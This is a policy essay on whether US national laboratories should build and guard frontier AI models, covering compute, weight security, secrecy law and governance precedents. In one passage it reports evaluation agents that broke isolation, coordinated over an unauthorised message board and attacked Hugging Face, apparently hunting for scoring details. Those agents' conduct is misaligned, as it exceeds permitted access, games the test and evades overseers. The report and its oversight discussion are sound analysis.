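Developing a series of such models costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. At Anthropic's rate, the $513 million that Congress gave the two leadership computing facilities for fiscal year 2026 would last less than five days. The more than $5 billion that the government has promised for expanding the Genesis Mission would last about six and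 a half weeks, and much of that money is not for computers. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve paying customers.

Companies have much larger machines. In August 2024 xAI started up Colossus, a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in Tennessee. Since then, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If this rate continued until December 2026, the largest site would be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. A Blackwell GPU does about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, so Solstice would have about a sixth of that site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named SpaceX's Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, as the world's largest site in November.

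The government could train a model on rented machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. DOE could rent some of the rest, as AI start-ups do, without waiting for a new building. But the large developers' share was growing, so renting may become harder or more expensive.

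### Nearly ten years for Aurora

Argonne's Aurora shows how late a government purchase can run. In April 2015, DOE announced that Intel would deliver the machine in 2018, with a peak speed of 180 petaflops. The design relied on a future Intel processor, Knights Hill. Intel cancelled the chip in 2017, and DOE changed the order to an exascale machine due in 2021. Aurora now needed a new Intel GPU, Ponte Vecchio, which manufacturing problems delayed.

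Engineers installed the last of Aurora's 10,624 nodes in June 2023, and the machine passed one exaflop in May 2024. Argonne opened it fully to researchers in January 2025, almost ten years after the original announcement. The finished computer has about ten times the peak speed of the 2015 design, but scientists at Argonne had to use older machines for years.

Lockwood uses Frontier, which arrived sooner, for his comparison with industry. Oak Ridge took four years to go from hundreds of petaflops to more than an exaflop, and he says Microsoft made a similar step in less than two. At Colossus, xAI and Nvidia ran the first job less than three weeks after installing the first rack. That figure excludes the time spent preparing the building, but xAI said the whole project took only 122 days.

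Aurora, like Frontier, needed new chips, while xAI bought chips Nvidia was already selling. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood himself defends late supercomputers on the grounds that building the first machine of its kind is risky.

A delay is expensive for a general scientific computer, but the machine can still do the research it was built for. Delay matters more in AI because competing clusters keep growing. Suppose a laboratory asked for bids on a machine equal to the world's largest AI cluster and received it four years later. If the largest cluster's capacity kept doubling every seven months, the new machine would have less than a hundredth of that capacity when it arrived. Shortages of electricity or chips could slow that growth, but probably not enough to make a four-year wait acceptable.

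### What public machines have trained

Researchers have already trained general language models on public supercomputers. Training a conventional model takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter for each token it reads. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.

An early example is BLOOM, which an international group of researchers called BigScience trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. Training it on about 350 billion tokens took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

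Switzerland went further with Apertus, which two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, the centre's main machine, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Apertus took about as much compute as four and a half average INCITE awards on Frontier, or 16 days of the whole machine. That is about a third of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a sixteenth of 10^26 operations. Apertus was not competitive with the best commercial models of 2025. Its developers did not give it the long reinforcement learning that companies use to produce strong reasoning models.

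But the Swiss team had other goals. It published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outsiders can trace a model's behaviour back to its training text. It also left out websites whose owners had told AI developers not to collect their pages, and included text in more than 1,000 languages. Few companies would accept these limits on a product they had to sell.

Argonne's AuroraGPT began with more ambitious plans, which the laboratory and Intel announced in 2023, for a family of AI models for science with up to a trillion parameters. A conventional model of that size, trained on as many tokens as Apertus, would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 230 days on all of Frontier. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less.

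The AuroraGPT models the team has publicly described are much smaller, with around seven billion parameters. Training one on two trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its size, would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what the trillion-parameter model would need. An average INCITE award on Frontier could cover 16 such runs. The project has given Argonne's staff experience preparing scientific text and training models on Intel's GPUs, but it hasn't shown that a national laboratory can produce a frontier model.

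### Can government keep pace?

Lockwood thinks lab machines can't train a frontier model. He left a job at a DOE laboratory to work on AI infrastructure in industry, so he knows both sides but has a stake in industry. In his notes on government and AI, he writes that government "will never catch up" because paying customers are more demanding than public researchers. If the Frontier supercomputer is late, a physicist waits another six to twelve months, but AI companies can make or lose fortunes over a few months' delay.

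He also blames the way government works. Officials may choose a site for political reasons rather than for its power and cooling, and lengthy reviews come before each large purchase. Budgets can swing by 8 percent from year to year, which makes it hard to keep partners and staff. DOE also rewards researchers for publishing papers and winning grants, while an AI company rewards engineers for building products customers use.

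Lockwood considers staffing the biggest problem. A 2024 Vanderbilt University report argued for public AI, from computer chips to finished applications, and suggested that a "mission-driven staff" might cost less than the industry's. Lockwood replied that leading AI specialists have far better offers elsewhere. To attract them, the government would need to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. The laboratories' contractors can pay more than a federal agency, but an AI company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing can easily outbid them.

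His argument about pace is well supported, since the dates of Frontier, Aurora and Colossus are public. His "never" is less certain. Kaplan's disclosure means a machine of Solstice's size could do the final run, and Lux took 13 months instead of four years. But McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research, which would favour the companies that already have the best AI.

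Another good reply to Lockwood is that a public model can be useful without matching the companies' best, and he accepts much of this himself. Many of the "foundation models for science" that laboratory researchers praise have only a few billion parameters, and he says a large machine can train one in a couple of hours. He advises DOE to concentrate on those models and on its scientific data, and to use industry's models to generate extra training examples, a technique called distillation. Genesis Science 1 divides the work in a similar way, with the laboratories supplying data and a company supplying the computing.

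The reply works better for some models than for others. A laboratory that builds a general assistant for chemists competes directly with the companies. Lockwood argues that a larger general language model will beat a smaller one adapted to a single subject, so the chemists would probably ignore the laboratory's version. A model that predicts the weather or the behaviour of a fusion plasma learns from measurements and simulations instead of ordinary text. The laboratories have more of that data than any AI company, and a chatbot cannot replace such a model.

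Lockwood also sees a special role for government in making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. Safety researchers often need a model whose whole history they can inspect, including the training data, and the leading companies don't provide one. A model of Apertus's size would be enough for many of these experiments, but less useful for studying dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

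## Would lab security protect a frontier model?

A government that trained a frontier model would have to protect it from theft. The weapons laboratories' classified networks would secure a model far better than an open machine like Frontier would, though perhaps not against a determined effort by a major foreign power. They would also put the model out of reach of most scientists who might want to use it.

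### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is the model's weights. A thief who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model, and can ignore any limits the developer placed on its use. The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Training methods are valuable too, since a rival who learned them could build a better model with the same computers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. Blocking large downloads helps protect weights, which fill terabytes, but does little to protect a method that may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

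Sometimes the danger is in what the model produces. An authorized user might get its help with a weapon without ever accessing the weights. A result such as a new way to break a code can itself be a secret.

Foreign intelligence services are the attackers with the most resources. CSIS cites FBI warnings that China and other governments are targeting American AI companies, and notes that OpenAI has reported break-ins by people seeking details of its models' design. Insiders need less skill because they already have access. Developers also have to watch their own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

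### RAND's five levels

RAND grades a developer's security by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice throughout, with weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without freely copying them, and two independent layers of defence |
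| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for the most sensitive Top Secret material, and eight independent layers |

The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They largely agreed about the lowest two levels but much less about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

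In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which security experts developed with AI companies and government partners, translates SL5 into specific controls. It starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which Guo and colleagues also used for supercomputers, and sets out what an organisation must add. The standard gives developers a target, but it isn't evidence that any of them has reached SL5.

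### Placing the laboratories on the scale

The laboratories do not appear to have rated themselves on RAND's scale, but their published rules allow a rough placement.

Frontier is probably at about SL2 in normal use. Its login tokens, account checks and monitoring would stop most opportunistic hackers. But a team that trained a model there could copy all its weights, since researchers normally control their own data. SL3 requires an interface that makes copying difficult and keeps outside software to a minimum, whereas Frontier's users bring in software from all over the internet. SL4 also requires FedRAMP High, a federal standard for unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic, but Frontier normally applies the weaker moderate controls. The Citadel enclave, which cuts its nodes off from the internet, is closer to SL3, but Oak Ridge designed it mainly to protect data such as health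 records from outsiders and other projects.

A classified network like Livermore's meets many SL4 requirements and some SL5 requirements. It has no connection to the internet, its users hold clearances, and guards control the buildings. It falls short of SL5 in at least one respect, because it holds information only up to Secret. SL5 also requires software and hardware to come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source, and the laboratories buy commercial chips. Public documents don't provide enough information to check some of the remaining requirements, such as the number of independent layers.

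Even isolated networks use encryption, for example to protect data travelling between sites. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. The weapons laboratories have been best at keeping outsiders off their classified networks and worst at controlling their own staff, as the Wen Ho Lee case showed. A file of several terabytes would take a long time to smuggle over a slow connection, but it would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Los Alamos blocked its USB ports after 2006 for a similar reason.

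### One file, every subject

Need-to-know rules divide the laboratories' secrets by subject, but an administrator cannot divide a model's weights to give a chemist only the chemistry.

If a laboratory trained a model on Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that is secret as soon as it is created, DOE would presumably have to treat all the weights as Restricted Data. Users would then need a clearance even for unclassified work such as fertiliser research. A model trained only on public text might also combine published facts into a weapon design that nobody had written down, and under the Atomic Energy Act that design could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it.

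A developer can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, train separate models for separate groups, or check questions and answers as people use the model. The NNSA helped with the last of these in 2025, when it worked with Anthropic on a program that separates harmless conversations about nuclear matters from worrying ones. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests. The weapons laboratories' knowledge was useful even though they did not hold the model. But a thief who had the weights could run the model without the program, so the weights still need protection suited to the most dangerous subject they cover.

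### A model that people can reach

At SL5, RAND's highest security level, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. Customers use most frontier models all the time, over the internet, and RAND concluded that developers would need more research to protect such a service at SL5.

A lab could put users on the isolated network along with the model, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's models on Venado. This works for weapons scientists because they already have clearances and suitable workstations, but DOE would have to clear the university researchers in the Genesis Mission and give them secure rooms.

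RAND also suggests keeping the weights inside specialised hardware that accepts questions and sends out only answers. The hardware could also cap how much data leaves each second. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and each user receives 100 tokens a second, or about 400 bytes. A service for 100 simultaneous users would need to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. With the cap set at that rate, a thief who took over the entire channel would need 19 months to copy the weights. A service for 10,000 users would need a cap 100 times higher, which would cut the time to about six days.

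Some of RAND's experts thought these caps were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt the service. The arithmetic suggests that either group could be right, depending on the number of users. No such cap would stop a rival from collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them.

### Who could work on it?

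A Q clearance normally requires US citizenship. The government occasionally lets foreigners see some classified information, but not Restricted Data.

In MacroPolo's 2022 figures, China and the United States each supplied just under two-fifths of the leading AI researchers at American institutions. MacroPolo assigned researchers to the country where they earned their first degree, so the figures include some who have since become citizens and do not show exactly how many a citizenship rule would exclude. The figures are also four years old. Still, students on temporary visas have recently earned more than half of the computer science doctorates at American universities, so the supply of new researchers depends heavily on foreigners.

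The effect would depend on how many people needed a clearance. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A project could probably find a few dozen citizens to look after the weights, and everyone else could work through a restricted interface.

Protecting training methods would affect far more people, because the researchers who invent the methods carry them in their heads. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Many AI researchers, including citizens, could avoid these restrictions by joining a company. A government project might have to choose between guarding its methods closely and hiring the people most likely to improve them.

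Citizenship is also an imperfect guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, both gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working as scientists at wartime Los Alamos.

### Software with someone else's account

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the attack as inadvertent on OpenAI's part and reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have acted sooner to prevent it. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mostly to be looking for information about the evaluation's scoring.

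The laboratories' checks on users would do little about this, because they vet people, who may fear prosecution or losing their careers. An agent usually works through the account of whoever started it, so the computer treats its actions as that person's. If a weapons scientist with a Q clearance started an agent, it could open all the files the scientist could and search them much faster.

Physical isolation would help more. An agent on a classified network could not attack a website, because the network would have no connection to the internet. It could still reach other files and machines inside the laboratory, which might hold weapons data. The laboratories could give agents separate accounts with fewer permissions, stop them from communicating with one another unless the task required it, and monitor them with software fast enough to shut them down. Citadel's practice of wiping nodes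 after each job would also make it harder for an agent to leave anything behind.

### Who can declare a calculation secret?

AI companies have also begun to produce results that the government might want to keep secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

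The companies handled later findings very differently. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies jointly disclosed that AI companies had found problems with some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

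They did not mention a pause in research. But the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked for one and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that every company had complied, and wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

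The NSA's power to order a pause is doubtful, because American secrecy law depends heavily on who produced the information and what it is about.

| Law or order | What it covers | Would it cover a company's code-breaking result? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produced the information | No |
| Executive Order 13526 of 2009 | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, once an authorised official classifies it | Probably not, if the company did the work for itself |
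| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Inventions in patent applications | Only if the company applied for a patent |
| Export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad or sharing it with foreign citizens | Possibly, though published research is generally exempt |

The government has tried to stretch these powers before. In 1978 it used patent law to impose secrecy on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had invented, but it withdrew the order after protests. In the early 1980s, researchers and the NSA agreed on a voluntary system in which cryptographers could send the agency their papers before publishing them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of strong encryption software but eventually dropped many of those rules.

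The NSA is now considering stricter measures, according to the Reuters report, which might include requiring security clearances for AI workers who do sensitive cryptography and giving the agency a first look at important results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Clearances would bring the citizenship problem into private companies, since a foreign researcher could lose access to work they had started.

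The companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work was done and who saw it. The companies also depend on the government's goodwill. In June President Trump ordered three agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and he called it a de facto licensing system. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. A company that needs approval for its next product may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

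The law would be much simpler inside a laboratory. If Livermore's staff had found the same weaknesses on a government computer, they would have been working for the government, and an authorised official could have classified the result that day. This makes laboratory custody more attractive to officials who want control. But the government could also keep a weakness secret to spy on others while the public went on using the faulty encryption. The companies' approach in December at least led to a public warning, though it didn't include enough detail for outsiders to check it.

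### Should the laboratories hold the weights?

The weapons laboratories already have isolated computers, guards and cleared staff, which an AI company would take years to match. They also have people who can recognise a nuclear secret when a model produces one. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's reports, calls in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach the highest security level. The laboratories would be good places to test its methods.

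Holding dangerous models in one place might also keep them from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a more ambitious plan, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and controls its development worldwide. It rates the risk of misuse as low, because the government could limit who had the technology and apply safeguards centrally, but rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high, partly because other countries might join the race. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher want an international halt to advanced AI development. Storing a model in a guarded building would be much less provocative than trying to dominate the world with it, though a rival government might not be able to tell which was happening.

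A frontier model would make the weapons laboratories an even more attractive target, and the people who came to work on it would put more insiders near nuclear secrets. Oversight of the laboratories has often found problems late, and secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to notice a model behaving dangerously. The NSA is another candidate within government. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for weaknesses, which probably underrates the laboratories on nuclear matters but is more plausible for hacking and codes.

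Laboratory custody makes the most sense for a model that has learned classified information or that only a few cleared people need to use. The isolation that makes a weapons laboratory safe would remove most of the benefit of a model meant to serve thousands of scientists. Companies and open facilities could still adopt some of the laboratories' methods, such as strictly controlling portable drives and using separate networks for the most sensitive work.

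A warhead design can stay dangerous for decades, but guarding a model's weights stops being useful once someone else publishes an equally capable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of the strongest protections might take years to prepare. If DOE began building them only after training a dangerous model, rivals might catch up before the protections were ready.

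## Should government build its own frontier models in the labs?

People who want the American government to develop frontier AI disagree about who should do the work. Most of their plans borrow something from the national laboratories, as does one of the alternatives.

| Proposal | Who would build the models | What it takes from the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Public option | Government employees | Publicly owned computers and secure sites |
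| Nationalised companies | The companies' present staff, on public pay | Research institutions that Congress funds and oversees |
| Manhattan Project for AI | Mainly companies, with government money | One urgent mission |
| Allied partnership | Companies, the United States and its allies | Investment shared with companies |
| New laboratory at the Department of Commerce | Nobody, since it would mostly test other people's models | Management by a contractor |
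| No government developer | Companies | Nothing |

### A public option

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, made a detailed case for the first of these in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the government to build data centres, train its own models and hire people to do both, while private companies continue to operate. They also want the government to regulate those companies like public utilities.

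Sitaraman and Pascal's best argument is that if a few companies own all the best models, the government will depend on them, and they can overcharge it or refuse to let it use the models in ways they dislike. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist, asked in reply when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over politics. Something close to that happened in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. But the Pentagon could also turn to Anthropic's competitors, so a competitive market already gives it some of the independence that Sitaraman and Pascal want from a public model.

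They also argue that companies neglect problems that make little money, such as running veterans' benefits well. The journalist Ezra Klein made a similar case in the New York Times in May 2026. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) summarises his proposals as a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed buyers for AI that solves public problems, and new public datasets. He notes that AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins depended on the Protein Data Bank, which public money has supported since the 1970s. This example supports public data more than a public model, because a company, Google DeepMind, built the best-known system trained on the data bank.

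The public option relies on public ownership, which has worked well at the laboratories, where thousands of scientists have used machines that no university could afford. It also relies on government security. Sitaraman and Pascal call the government "generally quite good" at protecting dangerous materials and secrets. That is fair to the laboratories' classified networks, but the Wen Ho Lee case and the missing drives at Los Alamos suggest it is generous to the people who work on them.

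However, Sitaraman and Pascal reject the way the laboratories operate. They blame outsourcing for high prices, poor work and a loss of expertise inside government. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, and companies build their computers. Lockwood says DOE has advanced science this way for decades, and he doubts that bringing the work inside government would make it cheaper or more likely to finish on time. The laboratories' history mostly supports him, but it also supports Sitaraman and Pascal's point that a buyer needs its own experts. Laboratory scientists could write Frontier's specification and judge the bids because they understood the hardware.

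### Turning companies into laboratories

The government could also take over the companies that already build frontier models. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders suggest doing this if the companies fail, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They think failure is plausible because models cost a lot to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. Under their plan, the government would split each company in two. A public body similar to a national laboratory would develop the models, and utilities like those that supply water would run the data centres. Congress would oversee the research, and developers could stop duplicating one another's training runs.

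The companies have not failed. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. Belfield points out that nationalising AI companies at market prices could cost trillions, while seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. Some people still favour nationalisation, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, whose *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

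Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. This would give up one of the laboratories' main advantages, because their contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If the industry collapsed, those salaries would presumably fall, so a public laboratory might keep more staff than the figures suggest. But the best people could still leave for the surviving companies.

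### A Manhattan Project, alone or with allies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. The strongest argument for the programme is that such AI might give the first country to build it a lasting military advantage. A government can direct money, electricity and chips to one goal faster than a market would.

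The original Manhattan Project is impressive evidence that government can carry out a single urgent mission quickly. The army took charge in September 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. But no company was already building atomic bombs, whereas several are already building frontier models with far more money than DOE has. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money, and Anthropic alone now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in less than a year. The commission seems to have recognised this, because it mainly asked Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. Its plan is closer to defence procurement than to a government-run project like Los Alamos.

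Belfield doubts that the United States would attempt a fully state-run project, because of its cost, the lawsuits it would provoke and the government's lack of recent practice. He prefers a partnership between AI companies, the United States and its allies. He ranks the options from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| What the project should be | Private companies | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
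| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements, and he writes that experts have reached no consensus. The ranking also does not show how large the gaps between options are. An allied project that came first on five measures would be useless if it could never start.

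Nuclear history supports his warning that excluded allies may build their own. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries did not resume close cooperation until 1958. Since then the American weapons laboratories have shared even Restricted Data with British ones, which shows that allies can work together on very dangerous technology. But these two countries have long shared intelligence, and a dozen partners would be harder to manage.

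Belfield compares his project to the F-35 fighter, for which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of access. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns. Cost-sharing also matters less than it seemed to in 2024, when he expected training runs to be far larger than those most Claude models now need. The laboratories' own partnerships have a short, mixed record. Lux arrived fairly quickly, but the much larger Solstice still has no public opening date.

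### The case against any government developer

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all these plans. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), he argues that a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished". He says the government would have to outbid the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, and politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, and the tax agency's outdated software. Adam Thierer also opposes government control and ownership of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

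The laboratories are a fairer comparison than Healthcare.gov, since they regularly build and run some of the world's most advanced computers. Their record partly supports Nighohossian, because Aurora arrived nearly ten years after DOE announced it. He also compares developing AI to building a mobile phone, which he thinks the government should leave to companies. But companies have little reason to build some scientific models. His argument is much stronger against a public rival to ChatGPT, which would duplicate something people can already buy.

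### A laboratory that tests models

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes a more modest institution. The Department of Commerce would sponsor a National AI Laboratory run by a contractor, as most DOE laboratories are. Its staff would measure what AI models can do, look for security risks and help to write technical standards. They would experiment mostly on models others had trained, which takes millions of dollars of computing a year, whereas training one industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions a year. For a full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a government-sponsored centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

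The contractor arrangement has a good record of attracting scientists who would not join the civil service, but the federation mentions complaints that DOE micromanages its laboratories. Setting up a new centre also takes about 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the length of task AI models can complete would grow about 30-fold in that time.

The federation also wants its laboratory to support Commerce's efforts to sell American AI abroad. An evaluator whose sponsor wants a product to sell has a reason to go easy on it. The United States has combined similar roles before, with nuclear power.

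### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. At first the government owned all the reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licences from the commission, which now had to help a new industry grow while protecting the public from it. Some of its leaders cared more about helping the industry. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, worried that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth.

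In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's own safety experts reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit about two months later. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was injured.

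The commission also withheld unwelcome results produced by its laboratories. In 1957 it published an estimate by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When Brookhaven repeated the study in the mid-1960s for the bigger reactors companies were planning, the estimate rose to about 45,000. The commission did not release that work until 1973.

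In 1961 the commission tried to solve the problem internally by giving its regulators a separate director, who reported straight to the commissioners. But the same five commissioners still controlled both regulation and promotion, and the regulators relied on safety research managed by the division promoting new reactors. That division's head, Milton Shaw, focused mostly on a new design, the breeder reactor.

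The weakness became obvious when engineers in Idaho tested a small-scale model of an emergency cooling system in 1970 and 1971. The system was supposed to flood a reactor's core if a pipe broke, but about 90 percent of the water poured out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the commission had already licensed reactors that relied on such systems. At the commission's hearings from January 1972 to July 1973, engineers from Oak Ridge and Idaho contradicted its assurances.

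Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, had also pressed for more attention to safety. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his post in 1973, after 18 years. Neither the contractor that ran Oak Ridge nor the congressional committee protected him. The committee was supposed to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission but was just as keen on nuclear power.

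In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975. The laboratories, weapons and research went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

A presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old enthusiasm for nuclear power still influenced the regulators even after the separation. The industry has since complained that the regulators are slow and overcautious. They have some reason to be, since the public is much more likely to blame them for an accident than for a power station that was never built.

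DOE also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants, where Congress never fully separated running the plants from regulating their safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate these plants, so DOE sets most of the safety rules for its own contractors there. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a DOE plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board for such sites in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

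### Bills that would make DOE the judge

The plan closest to the old commission was a 2024 Senate bill. It would have had DOE both develop AI models and evaluate AI's risks, with $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Congress never passed the bill.

More recent bills would give DOE only the job of evaluating models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would apply to anyone who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model for commercial use. Developers would have to take part in a DOE testing programme and hand over their code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. DOE would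 attack the models' safeguards as a skilled adversary would, and look for deception and loss of human control.

As written, the bill requires developers to take part, but a company could still release a model after a damning report from DOE. DOE would therefore have less power over AI than the Atomic Energy Commission had over reactors.

The bill would also not cover many of the best models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they fall below its threshold. DOE could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. A model that DOE built purely for government use would probably be excluded too, because the bill covers models meant for commerce.

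DOE would have conflicts of interest even if it built no frontier model. OpenAI supplies models to Los Alamos, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are donors to the Genesis Mission, so DOE would be testing models from its own suppliers and donors. Its laboratories are also helping a company build Genesis Science 1. Under the bill, DOE would also have to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The laboratories would be an obvious home for a nationalised model, so DOE would be advising Congress on whether to expand the department.

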